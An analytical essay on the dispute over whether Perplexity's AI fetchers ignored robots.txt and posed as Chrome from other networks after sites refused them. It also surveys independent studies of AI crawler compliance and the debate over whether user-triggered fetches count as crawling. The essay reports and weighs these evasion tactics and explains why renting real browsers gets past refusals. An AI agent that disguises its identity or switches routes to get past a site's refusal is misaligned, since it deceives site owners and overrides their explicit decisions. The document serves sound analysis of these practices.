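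Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, denied in a phone interview that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt and lying about it (Fast Company Middle East, *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations*). He said the crawler that WIRED had found belonged to another company that provided crawling and indexing services to Perplexity. He wouldn't name the company, citing a nondisclosure agreement. When the interviewer asked whether Perplexity had told it to stop crawling WIRED, Srinivas replied, "It's complicated."

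This defence was plausible, because Knight's rule looked for the names of known AI bots and would not have stopped a supplier's crawler that used a different name. But it did less to excuse the company than its crawler. Srinivas accepted that Perplexity relied on outside crawlers, and he didn't promise that they would stay away from websites that had blocked Perplexity's own.

Perplexity's August 2025 reply was more open than its 2024 explanation in that it named the outside company and gave a number, but it conceded less. In 2024, Srinivas said that a Perplexity supplier ran the unidentified crawler. In 2025, Perplexity said that nearly all the disputed requests had nothing to do with it, even though one of its own suppliers had sent them. The 2024 explanation, if true, accounts for how Perplexity could have obtained the text of a blocked page. The 2025 reply does not address this and accounts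 only for a number in Cloudflare's post.

Between the two disputes, while Perplexity was still developing its Comet browser, Srinivas also told The Verge that the company respected robots.txt and used third-party data providers only "for anything that doesn't allow us to scrape". Pixel Envy's *The Carelessness of Perplexity* takes this to mean that when a website refuses Perplexity, the company gets the same material from someone else. If so, a website owner who wants to keep Perplexity out has to block every scraper that might sell to it.

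Pixel Envy admits that this reading could be wrong, and The Verge's interviewer didn't ask Srinivas to explain. He might have meant providers that had licensed the material from its publishers, which would be unobjectionable. But if Pixel Envy is right, Perplexity's chief executive had described trying another route after a refusal, which is close to what Cloudflare later reported.

### Who answers for a contractor's requests

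If Perplexity sends Browserbase the address of a page and a rented browser opens it, Perplexity has chosen the page, the time, and a browser that doesn't give Perplexity's name. Browserbase has supplied the machine, but who owns the machine doesn't seem to matter. Perplexity also rents servers from Amazon, and nobody would call its crawling Amazon's for that reason.

The case is less clear when a supplier crawls the web on its own schedule and sells the results to many customers. The supplier decides which pages to fetch, and Perplexity may not know how the supplier got a particular page, since a business that buys search results can't inspect every request behind them. Pixel Envy's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas Responds* treats ignoring publishers' requests as unethical, whether Perplexity does it directly or through someone else.

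That is too hasty as a general rule, but it seems right for a website that has already told Perplexity to stay out. Perplexity then knows what the owner wants, whichever crawler supplies the text. It can evidently also address the issue in its contracts, because it says it has since changed its agreements with outside crawling companies to cover robots.txt.

Cloudflare's own rules also give more weight to who directs a browser than to who runs it. Cloudflare sells a browser-rental service, then named Browser Rendering, that resembles Browserbase's. Lee explains that this service can't be a verified bot, but that URL Scanner, a tool built on it, can, because one team directs the tool's traffic and signs it separately. Cloudflare's public directory now labels bots "direct" if their operator controls them and "intermediary" if end users can control them.

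By this principle, Perplexity was responsible for the requests it sent through Browserbase, up to 45,000 a day, and can't dismiss them as the work of another company's bot. The principle also means that Cloudflare was wrong if it attributed requests from Browserbase's other customers to Perplexity.

Perplexity might extend the principle and argue that its users direct its fetches, so the requests are really theirs. This argument has some merit when a user pastes in a web address and asks for a summary. But it doesn't justify the disguise, because a person who asks Perplexity a question doesn't choose which user-agent string its software sends and probably doesn't know the string exists.

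### What each company had to gain

Dwyer's description of the post as a "sales pitch" was partly accurate. In part of the post, Corral and colleagues explained which Cloudflare products would stop the undeclared requests. A month earlier, on what it called Content Independence Day, Cloudflare had announced a system that blocked AI training crawlers by default on new domains. It was also promoting "pay per crawl", under which AI companies would pay websites for access. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince*, the interviewer describes Prince as using Cloudflare's power to try to create a new business model for content.

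That model needs blocks that work, since few AI companies will pay for pages they can get free. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that control over access created scarcity, which gave publishers leverage in negotiations, and that Cloudflare's enforcement is far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt. A well-known AI company slipping past robots.txt and simple firewall rules was very good advertising for that enforcement. Cloudflare didn't play the accusation down. Its *Recent news* lists a CNBC item from the same day under a headline in which Cloudflare's chief executive compares Perplexity's conduct to that of North Korean hackers.

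But Cloudflare also risked giving its other customers a reason to leave if it falsely accused one of them in public. Perplexity was a customer, as the long reply pointed out, and by mid-2026 so were nearly 80% of leading AI companies, according to Weiss and colleagues. Cloudflare also had inside knowledge of the browser-rental business, so it is somewhat harder to believe that its engineers never considered a service like Browserbase.

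Perplexity's interest was simpler, because its product becomes worse or more expensive as more publishers block it or charge it. It could afford to pay publishers, and had already begun paying some. HotHardware's *Cloudflare Exposes Perplexity's Deceptive Web Crawling Tactics* puts its annual recurring revenue at $150 million. Admitting that it disguised requests would have strengthened the other publishers' complaints and made it harder to get back onto Cloudflare's list of verified bots.

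These motives are a reason for caution mainly where outsiders can't check a company's claims. They can't check Cloudflare's figure of 3 to 6 million requests or Perplexity's figure of 45,000, and each figure suits the company that published it. Perplexity could have supported its figure with usage records from Browserbase, which would have revealed little about how its product works. Cloudflare could have published the share of undeclared requests that followed a refusal of Perplexity-User on the same page, without revealing any of the fingerprint.

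## Independent measurements of whether AI fetchers obey robots.txt

Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups monitored AI companies' software on websites they controlled. Most tested whether the software obeyed robots.txt, which is only part of what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of ignoring, and most could recognise a fetcher only if it identified itself.

### Crawlers and assistants in 2024

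For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues set up two small websites and linked to them from other pages they controlled. One site's robots.txt used an asterisk to ban every bot, while the other's banned AI bots by name. From September 2024 to March 2025, the researchers monitored which bots visited and whether they obeyed.

Nine AI bots visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching it, which is strange because the researchers had not prompted that visit. PerplexityBot never visited, so there is no result for Perplexity.

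In November 2024, Liu and colleagues also prompted AI assistants to open the sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and obeyed it. They then tried 5,000 popular GPT apps, which are add-ons for ChatGPT, and traced the apps' page requests to 23 fetchers run by third parties. Only one of the 23 read the file and obeyed it. Twenty never requested it, one usually didn't, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug.

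These results are two years old, and OpenAI has since changed its policy for ChatGPT-User. The gap between the built-in fetchers and the third-party ones still matters because AI companies also get pages from outside suppliers, whose fetchers may never read robots.txt even if the company's own fetcher obeys it.

### Three robots.txt files on one website

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a larger experiment on a busy university website in early 2025. They changed its robots.txt every two weeks, first asking bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then permitting only one section of the site, and finally banning bots from all of it. The two stricter versions exempted eight bots, mostly search engines' crawlers. The researchers compared traffic under each version with traffic from January, when the file banned almost nothing.

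Each bot received a score from 0 to 1 for each rule. For the delay, the score is the share of gaps between a visitor's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the permitted section, it is the share of requests that went to that section or to robots.txt. For the full ban, it is the share of requests that went to robots.txt, which bots could still fetch.

Kim and colleagues classify PerplexityBot as an AI search crawler and ChatGPT-User as an assistant. The table gives the scores for AI search crawlers as a group and for ChatGPT-User.

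| Bot | 30-second delay | One permitted section | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityBot | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Applebot (Apple) | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All AI search crawlers | 0.895 | 0.673 | 0.348 |
| ChatGPT-User | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |

Under the full ban, a crawler's score is the share of its requests that are for robots.txt. Only a score of 1, which means that the bot requested nothing else, shows obedience, so the group's 0.348 does not mean that its crawlers obeyed the ban 35% of the time. Suppose a crawler sends 100 requests during the two weeks, 35 for robots.txt and 65 for pages. It scores 0.35, but all 65 page requests violate the ban. If it had fetched the same 65 pages and checked robots.txt 65 times, it would have scored 0.5 with the same number of violations.

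The group's score also averages crawlers that behaved very differently. Amazonbot obeyed the ban completely, while Applebot hardly obeyed it at all. Yet Applebot obeyed Liu and colleagues' bans at around the same time, so its low score may reflect how the university's file was written. That file still allowed Googlebot by name, and some crawlers follow Googlebot's rules when a file doesn't mention them.

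ChatGPT-User's perfect score in March 2025 fits what Liu and colleagues saw the previous November. It is harder to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' log from the same month, in which ChatGPT-User ignored a ban on one directory. But Kim and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-User ignored the rule that permitted only one section. It may have handled bans on a whole site correctly but mishandled rules about parts of one.

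### PerplexityBot's scores

When robots.txt allowed only one section of the site, 90% of PerplexityBot's requests complied, clearly more than in January, when the site was open, so the bot evidently read the file and followed it. Under the full ban, its compliance score was not measurably different from January's, and it requested about four banned pages each time it fetched robots.txt.

An outdated copy of the file might explain some of this. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week, so PerplexityBot could have kept reading the permitted section after the ban began. But its score is above zero, so it fetched the new file at least once, and an outdated copy does not explain violations after that fetch.

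PerplexityBot may also have made few visits. It was not among the 20 busiest bots on the university's 36 websites, and the 20th made only 561 visits in 40 days.

Another possibility is that Perplexity was keeping its promise as it understood it. The promise not to index a site's text still allows a short summary, which is hard to write without fetching the page. The two research teams disagreed about whether Perplexity had promised anything. Liu and colleagues list Perplexity as claiming that PerplexityBot respects robots.txt, while Kim and colleagues list it as making no such claim.

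Later evidence is more favorable to Perplexity. Seiden and colleagues ran websites that showed each visitor different invented details. In spring 2026 they added a robots.txt ban to ten sites that had previously been open to all. A week later, Perplexity still repeated details from those sites. After two weeks it had stopped, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still repeated them.

Perplexity was still repeating details from the ten sites that the researchers had taken offline, so it had not simply lost the text of the sites that banned it. It seems to have detected the ban and dropped the text. This result is only suggestive because each group had just ten sites, but it is the best independent evidence that Perplexity's index obeys robots.txt.

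None of this concerns Perplexity-User, which does not appear in Kim and colleagues' results.

### TollBit's figures for 2026

TollBit's *State of the Bots* for the first half of 2026 found that ChatGPT-User had reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that listed it in robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's August 2026 article *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. Bytespider and Youbot, the crawler of the search company You.com, had similar rates. The report covers identified AI bots from 40 scraping vendors across 3,906 publishers, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. TollBit is independent of Cloudflare and Perplexity, but it benefits if publishers worry about bots.

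TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. Nearly half of the sites is still a lot, but the figure depends partly on how many requests a fetcher makes. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that ChatGPT-User was about 16 times as active as Perplexity's agent in late 2025. If both ignored robots.txt equally, ChatGPT-User would still reach disallowed pages on more sites because it makes more visits. More sites also disallow ChatGPT-User than any other AI page fetcher. PPC Land points out that when nothing enforces the rule, the bot that the most sites disallow can easily also be the one that bypasses the rule on the most sites.

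Search Engine Journal reports that 13% of sites in Europe and 26% in North America disallow Perplexity-User. The article gives no figure for how often Perplexity-User bypassed those rules. A high figure would not be very surprising, given Perplexity's stated policy.

### How many sites ban or refuse AI fetchers

TollBit's publishers have more reason than most site owners to ban AI bots. In a wider sample, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of robots.txt files contained only rules that applied to all bots. Among the files with rules for particular bots, 7.5% named ChatGPT-User and 6.5% named PerplexityBot.

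Many site owners block bots outright instead of using robots.txt. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024, first as an ordinary Chrome browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 1,433 sites (14%) responded differently to the Anthropic names, usually by refusing them. Only 35 of those sites also restricted both names in robots.txt. A study of obedience to robots.txt therefore misses most of the owners who block crawlers outright, as the Cloudflare customers who complained about Perplexity did.

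Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured what websites return to automated visitors. The study used a simple script and an automated browser, and did not test any AI company's fetcher. In October 2026, both programs requested the same 7,293 pages. Sites refused the script on 21.5% of them. The browser then got a response marked as successful on 43.5% of the refused pages, although some of those responses would have contained only an error message or a bot check.

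Both programs sent the same Chrome user-agent string, so the string can't explain the difference in their results. Running a real browser, which executes a page's scripts, got past refusals that a false user-agent string alone did not. This opened up at most about 9% of the pages in the sample. An AI company that wanted to get past a refusal would therefore have a practical reason to rent browsers from a service like Browserbase, though Zhang's results don't show that any company did.

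### Fetchers that give no name

Zhang's programs obeyed robots.txt but never identified themselves as bots. On the university website they would have looked like two people using Chrome.

The other studies have trouble detecting such visitors. Liu and colleagues identified crawlers by their user-agent strings, checking them against IP addresses where they could, and Kim and colleagues relied on the strings. TollBit wrote in *State of the Bots* (2025) that much of its analysis had focused on bots that declare themselves, and that AI browsers and agents were changing the situation. If PerplexityBot obeyed a ban and an undeclared browser then collected the page for Perplexity, these methods would count PerplexityBot as compliant and miss the browser. A company could therefore improve its measured compliance by disguising the requests that break the rules.

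This blind spot could be large. About 58% of the visits that Kim and colleagues logged came from user agents that matched no known bot. Many of those visits presumably came from people, but the requests that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity carried an ordinary Chrome user-agent string and would have fallen into the same group.

Kim and colleagues scored one group, headless browsers, that identifies its software but not its operator. Under the full ban, these browsers scored 0.011, the lowest of any group. Only about 14 of their 1,282 requests were for robots.txt. This doesn't implicate any particular company, but it suggests that the declared bots behave better than the rest of the traffic.

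### Tagged addresses

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues created a new page on their own server for each test, added a tag for one AI service to its address, and asked that service about the page. Nobody else had the address, so they could attribute any request for it to that service, whatever name or IP address the request used.

Between September and November 2026, researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in detail. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identified themselves. xAI's presented itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac and typically sent six requests per question. Its requests came from 7,774 IP addresses on about 1,260 networks. Of 100 requests the researchers checked by hand, 62 came from internet or phone providers, so blocking data-centre addresses would have missed most of them. Seiden and colleagues had also found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, used generic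 browser names, by tracing details they had invented. The agreement between two quite different methods is good evidence that both can detect disguised fetchers.

On Chen and colleagues' servers, which allowed every bot, Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, and ChatGPT-User never requested it. These results show which bots read the file, not whether they obey a ban. A fetcher that never reads the file can't follow it unless its operator gets a copy some other way. In a smaller check of ten consumer apps, including Perplexity's, only one clearly requested robots.txt before its first page.

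Chen and colleagues' test of how fetchers respond to refusals bears more directly on Cloudflare's accusation. When the server returned "403 Forbidden", the OpenAI and Anthropic fetchers each sent one request and stopped. The address was tagged, so a second attempt posing as a browser would have shown up. This supports Cloudflare's report that ChatGPT did not retry under a disguised identity after a block, although the test had only six runs per service and took place more than a year later. xAI's fetcher sent several requests at once, but it also did so for pages that loaded normally, so refusals don't seem to have prompted them.

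Chen and colleagues did not run the refusal test on Perplexity, though the method would suit it. A researcher could ask Perplexity about roughly 50 new pages on a server that refuses Perplexity-User by name and roughly 50 on a server that allows it, with a different tag in every address. If requests with a Chrome user agent arrived only for the refused pages, they would be disguised retries, and the log would show how many seconds after the refusal each one came. Tagged addresses can reveal only live fetches, so to trace text that reached Perplexity through an index or a supplier's crawler, the researcher would also need to put invented details in the pages, as Seiden and colleagues did.

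## Whether a page fetched for a user counts as crawling

Anyone who scores a fetcher on whether it obeys robots.txt assumes that the file applies to it. Perplexity says the file doesn't apply to Perplexity-User, because that fetcher visits a page only after a user asks a question.

Perplexity was already arguing this way in mid-2024. Platnick, a company spokesperson, told WIRED that a prompt containing a specific web address "doesn't trigger crawling behavior", according to Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024). Platnick said the software did only what users could have done themselves by opening the article, copying the text and pasting it into Perplexity. In its August 2025 reply to Cloudflare, Perplexity extended the argument to questions that contain no web address.

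### Perplexity's argument

Perplexity didn't number its steps, but the argument it published in 2025 runs roughly as follows:

1. A person asks a question that needs current information, such as what the latest reviews of a new restaurant say.
2. Perplexity's software visits only the pages it needs to answer that question.
3. It uses the text immediately, and neither stores it nor trains a model on it.
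4. Software that works like this does the job of a web browser or a human assistant, not of a crawler.
5. Restrictions meant for crawlers, including robots.txt, therefore don't apply to it.

Perplexity's factual claims are believable for Perplexity-User, but they don't describe everything the company does. Perplexity wrote that its AI doesn't have such information sitting in a database, but PerplexityBot exists to build an index. Seiden and colleagues also found Perplexity repeating text from websites that had been offline for two weeks.

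Pixel Envy's *On Robots and Text* describes a 2024 test in which its author asked Perplexity to summarise recent stories from the New York Times and WIRED, both of which disallowed PerplexityBot. The WIRED summary was about 17 hours out of date and the Times summary about two days. A live fetch would have returned the current stories, so Perplexity or one of its suppliers had probably collected the pages in advance. The argument that fetching a page for a user isn't crawling doesn't cover pages collected before the user asked.

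Seiden and colleagues' method could test the promise not to store what Perplexity-User fetches. A researcher would serve that fetcher alone a page containing an invented detail, take the page down, and ask Perplexity about the detail a week later from another account.

But storage matters less to the argument than Perplexity suggests. In the same reply, Perplexity lists link checking among the traditional jobs of bots, even though a link checker keeps no text and trains no model. Publishers care a great deal about what happens to their text after a fetch, but that doesn't determine whether the software that fetched it was a crawler. The argument depends almost entirely on the comparison with a browser or a human assistant.

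### The wording of RFC 9309

The question is hard to settle because the robots.txt standard, by Koster and colleagues, does not properly define a crawler. It comes closest with the sentence "Crawlers are automated clients." The main other clues to the term's meaning are its example of search engines and its remark that site owners may find it inconvenient when crawlers visit every address on a site.

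Koster and colleagues say in the standard that crawlers are automated, but leave open whether every automated visitor is a crawler. Pixel Envy goes further than their sentence by taking the standard to cover any non-human means of access.

Alex Kozak, a policy consultant who used to work on copyright policy at Google, argued in Techdirt that the context points to bulk access. Kozak wrote that people have for decades understood a crawler to be a system that visits many addresses and follows a method in its code to pick the next one. Kozak suspected that ambiguity about what counts as crawling lay behind the 2024 dispute over Perplexity, and suggested either extending RFC 9309 to user-directed agents or writing separate rules for them.

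Perplexity-User only partly fits Kozak's description. The software picks pages by its own method when a user asks an open question, but it opens only a handful of them and doesn't go through a whole site. If the user pastes in an address, it doesn't pick any pages.

Google's practice also supports Perplexity's side. RFC 9309 lists Google as the employer of three of its four authors, and Google runs several fetchers that ignore robots.txt when a user has asked for the page. Google evidently doesn't think the standard binds these fetchers. Google has its own interests here, and an employer's policy doesn't settle what a standard means. Still, the better reading is that RFC 9309 does not clearly cover a page fetched for a user.

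Obeying robots.txt would not be difficult for Perplexity-User. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may keep a copy of the file and should normally refresh it after 24 hours. If Perplexity-User did the same, it would need about one small extra request per website per day, however many people asked about the site.

### The reader's choice of software

Many people found the comparison with a browser persuasive. After Cloudflare's post, TechCrunch quoted commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who saw no reason to treat a language model that opens a page for them differently from their browser. A reader commenting under Kozak's article had similarly argued that the server delivers one page once, whether a person opens the page and pastes the text into an AI tool or the tool fetches it directly. Montti, in *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*,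 also thought Perplexity had a strong case on this point.

These views rest on the principle that readers, not websites, decide what software they read with. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay about a lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser, makes the fullest case for it. A reader can change a page's colours, strip it to plain text, use a screen reader or block trackers without the site's permission. The essay argues that if a site could dictate the software, it could also forbid ad blockers and sue browser makers who build one in. That is a serious worry, and anyone who thinks websites should be able to turn away AI assistants ought to explain why the same power wouldn't extend to ad blockers.

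Perplexity can also point to *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The draft defines a user agent as any software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user. Its examples include generative AI systems that summarise web pages or act on a user's instructions. Perplexity's assistant fits this definition, though the draft has no official endorsement and may change.

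The W3C draft also lists search engines as user agents. Google's search engine serves its users, and Googlebot still follows robots.txt. Under the draft, one service can be a user agent and run bots, though Perplexity wrote of a "fundamental difference between a user agent and a bot". Calling the assistant a user agent therefore doesn't settle whether robots.txt applies to its fetches.

Educated Guesswork's defence also fits Comet better than it fits Perplexity-User. Comet runs on the reader's own computer and can use the reader's passwords and cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning visitor. Educated Guesswork describes an agent that shares none of these as "just another Web client" that might as well be on a machine with no connection to the reader. That fairly describes Perplexity-User, which sends its requests from Perplexity's published addresses.

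However, where the software runs can't be the whole test. The same essay points out that a company could send its own instructions through a browser on somebody's computer, causing visits the person never asked for. It matters more whether a person is directing the fetch. Somebody who pastes in an address and asks for a summary clearly is, while somebody who asks a general question has chosen the subject but left Perplexity to choose the websites.

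### Lost visits and extra fetches

Publishers object mainly because of money. Someone who reads Perplexity's summary of a restaurant review may never open the review itself, where they would see advertisements and might subscribe. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* treated the dispute as a fight over the economics of the web.

One answer is that Perplexity links to its sources. Known Agents' *What is Perplexity-User?*, a page in a directory of bots, advises most site owners not to block the fetcher because they could lose visits from those links. However, PPC Land reports that visits from ChatGPT had grown 25-fold but were still far below those from search engines. Perplexity is smaller than ChatGPT, so its links are unlikely to replace many lost readers.

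Lost income doesn't make a fetch a crawl. Readers with ad blockers also earn the publisher no ad revenue, and nobody calls them crawlers. Googlebot is a crawler even though most publishers welcome it for the readers it brings. Lost income is a reason to let owners refuse AI assistants, but that is a different question from the one RFC 9309 covers.

Pixel Envy adds that a browser shows the reader what the publisher wrote, whereas Perplexity rewrites it. When its author asked for a complete paragraph from an article, Perplexity joined parts of two separate sections and presented them as one paragraph. Translation software also rewrites pages, and the W3C draft explicitly lists summaries among the things a user agent may produce. But the example does weaken the comparison with a browser, because a publisher whose words are scrambled has a complaint that ad blocking doesn't raise.

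A single question can also lead to several fetches. Someone who asks which cordless drill is best for brick walls hasn't asked for any particular page, and the software may open half a dozen, most of which that person would never have visited. In Perplexity's own restaurant example, the user likewise names no website and the AI goes to several.

Defenders can reply that a person comparing drills would open several tabs too. Unlike a crawler, the software also stops once it has enough for an answer, so the number of fetches depends on how many questions people ask rather than on the size of the website. This removes much of the inconvenience Koster and colleagues had in mind.

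Perplexity's promise not to store anything can increase the load on a publisher's server. If 10,000 people ask a question that one page answers, a search crawler needs to fetch that page only once, but a fetcher that stores nothing has to fetch it 10,000 times. If all 10,000 people would otherwise have visited the page themselves, the load would be no higher, but the publisher would still be worse off because it would deliver the page just as often without showing advertisements.

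None of this matters much for Cloudflare's test. Its engineers asked about particular domains, so Perplexity's software had little choice about what to fetch, and those fetches were about as close to a browser visit as an assistant's fetches get. The argument about user requests is therefore strongest here, and it could excuse Perplexity for ignoring the robots.txt files on the test sites.

### Rules that name Perplexity-User

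The meaning of "crawler" matters most when robots.txt uses an asterisk to ban all bots. An owner who wrote such a rule in 2015 wasn't thinking of AI assistants, and it is unclear what that owner would want now.

The owner's wishes are much clearer when a site's robots.txt file names Perplexity-User. An owner who disallows that fetcher by name has considered it and doesn't want it, whether or not its fetches count as crawling. According to Known Agents, 13% of the top websites it tracks have rules for Perplexity-User.

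Perplexity could still answer that a website has no veto over its readers' software, by name or otherwise. The owner's next step is a firewall. Botcrawl, another directory of bots, gives a rule for nginx, a widely used web server:

```
if ($http_user_agent ~* "Perplexity-User") { return 403; }
```

This rule blocks Perplexity-User by name, as did the rules set by the Cloudflare customers who complained. It applies even if Perplexity is right that fetching a page for a user isn't crawling.

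John Gruber's comparison of Perplexity with ChatGPT in Daring Fireball showed that user demand doesn't force an assistant to keep trying after a site refuses it. But the comparison doesn't prove that Perplexity had a duty to stop, since OpenAI may simply have been cautious.

Cloudflare also didn't clearly separate its complaint about robots.txt from its complaint about disguise. Corral and colleagues wrote that crawlers should be transparent and follow website directives, and they applied both expectations to Perplexity without arguing that fetching a page for a user counts as crawling. They needed that argument only for the complaint about robots.txt.

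### What could excuse posing as Chrome

Pixel Envy noted in 2024 that Perplexity's defenders were claiming both that robots.txt governs only automated crawling and that a fetch requested by a person isn't really automated, so it needn't be disclosed as such. Pixel Envy compared robots.txt to a sign on a door and checking user-agent strings to checking visitors' IDs.

The claim about disclosure is weak as it stands. A person starts the fetch, but a program sends it, and Perplexity acknowledges this every time it sends a request as Perplexity-User. Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant doesn't strengthen the claim, because a researcher's assistant who is turned away from a private library isn't entitled to come back with somebody else's library card.

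If Perplexity-User isn't a crawler, RFC 9309's recommendation that a crawler's user-agent string contain its name and describe its purpose doesn't apply to it. But that wouldn't justify using the name of another company's browser.

To defend the disguise, Perplexity would also need to show that websites discriminate unfairly against agents that identify themselves, and that it is acceptable for software to give a false name to get around this. Its warning about a "two-tiered internet" covers only the first point.

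#### How browsers came to use false names

The history of browsers somewhat supports that premise. In *Client hints or client lies?*, a developer of the Vivaldi browser recalls working on an older browser, Opera. When it tried to identify itself only as Opera, many sites blocked it or sent it faulty pages.

One large site checked whether visitors accepted cookies by sending one and looking for it on the next page. But its server sent the cookie only to browsers on a list of those that could handle cookies, and Opera wasn't on the list. The check therefore failed for Opera users, and the site displayed a message telling them to turn cookies on. Other sites read only one digit of the version number, so they treated Opera 10 as Opera 1.

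Vivaldi ran into similar trouble and eventually began identifying itself as Chrome to every site except a few known to handle its real name correctly. Educated Guesswork mentions that Brave, another browser based on Chrome's code, often does the same. Few people regard these browsers as impostors.

Chrome's own user-agent string included the name of another browser, Safari. In an exchange about *User-Agent Guidelines* (2010), Mark Nottingham proposed wording for the web's main protocol that would discourage software from using other products' names to claim compatibility. Someone replied that many developers would ignore the advice, adding that some people working on Chrome's code badly wanted to clean up the string, but the browser needed the word "Safari" in it to work.

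A false or borrowed name in a user-agent string isn't always wrong, so it would be silly to condemn Perplexity merely because its software allegedly used Chrome's name.

#### Where Perplexity's case differs

The site that told Opera users to switch on their cookies did so by mistake, and its owner was presumably glad to have those readers once the page worked. Vivaldi's false name helps its users get around a bug of this kind. A firewall rule against Perplexity-User is deliberate, so a false name would have helped Perplexity's software get around the site owner's decision.

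The distinction isn't absolute. Vivaldi's developer also describes a Japanese site that refused to serve its content unless the browser was Chrome, Microsoft Edge or Firefox, and some sites probably do exclude small browsers on purpose. But the order of events also differs. Vivaldi uses Chrome's name from the start, whereas Corral and colleagues report that Perplexity's software used it only after being refused. They report that it also changed networks, which isn't necessary to get around a badly written list of browsers.

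Software can also identify itself and remain compatible with sites that check for a common browser. OpenAI runs a search crawler whose user-agent string looks like that of Chrome 131 on a Mac, with "OAI-SearchBot" and the address of an explanatory page added at the end. A site that checks for "Chrome" finds it, and the owner can still block the crawler by name. Vivaldi's experience suggests that an extra name causes trouble on some sites, but that would not explain why software changes its name only after a site refuses it.

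#### If the refusal is unfair

If a website blocks Perplexity-User for a bad reason, or a firewall company blocks it by default and the owner has never thought about it, the reader can still open the page. Perplexity could report that the site blocked its fetcher and give the link. In its reply, Perplexity worried that a block could make someone researching a medical condition lose access to valuable information. That person would lose the summary and have to click a link, but could still read the information on the site.

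The argument is stronger for people who can't easily use the page themselves, such as a blind reader facing a badly built website. The assistant may be their only practical way to read the page, which would give them a good case for using software that gets past the block. But Perplexity didn't claim that the disputed fetches served such people.

The argument that a fetcher may disguise itself whenever a user wants a page is far too broad, because it would also cover scraping companies, whose customers want pages too. If all of them could fairly pose as Chrome, site owners could no longer use the user-agent string to refuse anyone and would have to put more pages behind challenges or logins. Much of the inconvenience would fall on ordinary readers.

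Readers gain no privacy when Perplexity's software identifies itself as Chrome. The name Perplexity-User reveals a company and not a person, and the site doesn't see the reader's IP address because the request comes from Perplexity's servers. This weakens any privacy defence based on the W3C draft, which says that user agents should reveal no more data to websites than necessary. The draft requires honesty towards the user but doesn't list a duty to tell websites the truth.

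The draft also requires a user agent to tell its user clearly what it does automatically and what the consequences are. By that standard, software that returns to a site under another name after being refused should at least tell its user. Some users would be happy with this, but others might not want it done on their behalf.

The complaint about discrimination still has one good point. A site can use one line of code to turn away a fetcher that gives its name, while one that poses as a browser often gets in. Chen and colleagues found xAI's fetcher posing as a browser, which puts honest operators at a disadvantage. That is a reason to reward honest identification, for instance by giving better treatment to agents that sign their requests, but it doesn't justify disguising a fetcher.

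### How other companies' policies moved

Perplexity cited Google as its precedent. Google publishes a list of "user-triggered fetchers", which generally ignore robots.txt because a user requested the fetch. Montti objected in August 2025 that the two were not comparable, since Google's fetchers did jobs such as reading a page aloud or checking that someone owned a website. In most of these cases, the user has chosen a specific page or the site's operator has requested the visit.

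The objection is much weaker now. In March 2026 Google launched Google-Agent, which AI agents on Google's servers use to browse the web and carry out tasks for users. Like Perplexity's assistant, these agents can choose where to go next. Google put Google-Agent on the same list, so it too generally ignores robots.txt.

But the precedent covers only half of what Cloudflare alleged, because the fetchers on Google's list identify themselves. Google-Agent's user-agent string includes a Chrome version number, but also the name "Google-Agent" and the address of a page about it. Its IP addresses are public. A site owner can block it with a firewall rule as short as the one for Perplexity-User.

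OpenAI took a similar position in December 2025. Its documentation had presented robots.txt as a way to manage all three of its main bots, including ChatGPT-User, but on 9 December it changed the text to mention only the search crawler and the training crawler. Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, spotted the change, and PPC Land reported it. OpenAI also added that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its actions. Some publishers saw this as relabelling what the software does to get around an established standard.

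PPC Land took the new wording to mean that ChatGPT-User would ignore robots.txt. The wording is vaguer than that, but Chen and colleagues' results support this reading, since they never saw ChatGPT-User request the file in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI gave essentially the same reason as Perplexity. The change made the robots.txt part of Cloudflare's comparison with ChatGPT out of date four months after Cloudflare published it, but did not affect the part about refusals.

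Anthropic took the opposite view of robots.txt. Its fetcher, Claude-User, also visits pages when somebody asks a question, but Anthropic tells site owners that they can use the file to block it. It warns them that doing so may make their sites less visible to its users. Anthropic also promises not to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Willison (2025) tried the feature in May 2025, just after its release, and found that the fetcher identified itself by name and appeared to obey robots.txt.

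Anthropic thus accepts that the fetch happens because a person asked, but still lets the website decide whether to allow it. Perplexity's conclusion about robots.txt is therefore a company's choice, not a consequence of how assistants work. Anthropic's promise is limited to its crawlers and fetchers, however. The browsers it hosts for Claude to complete tasks in use a different name, Claude-Agent, and have separate documentation.

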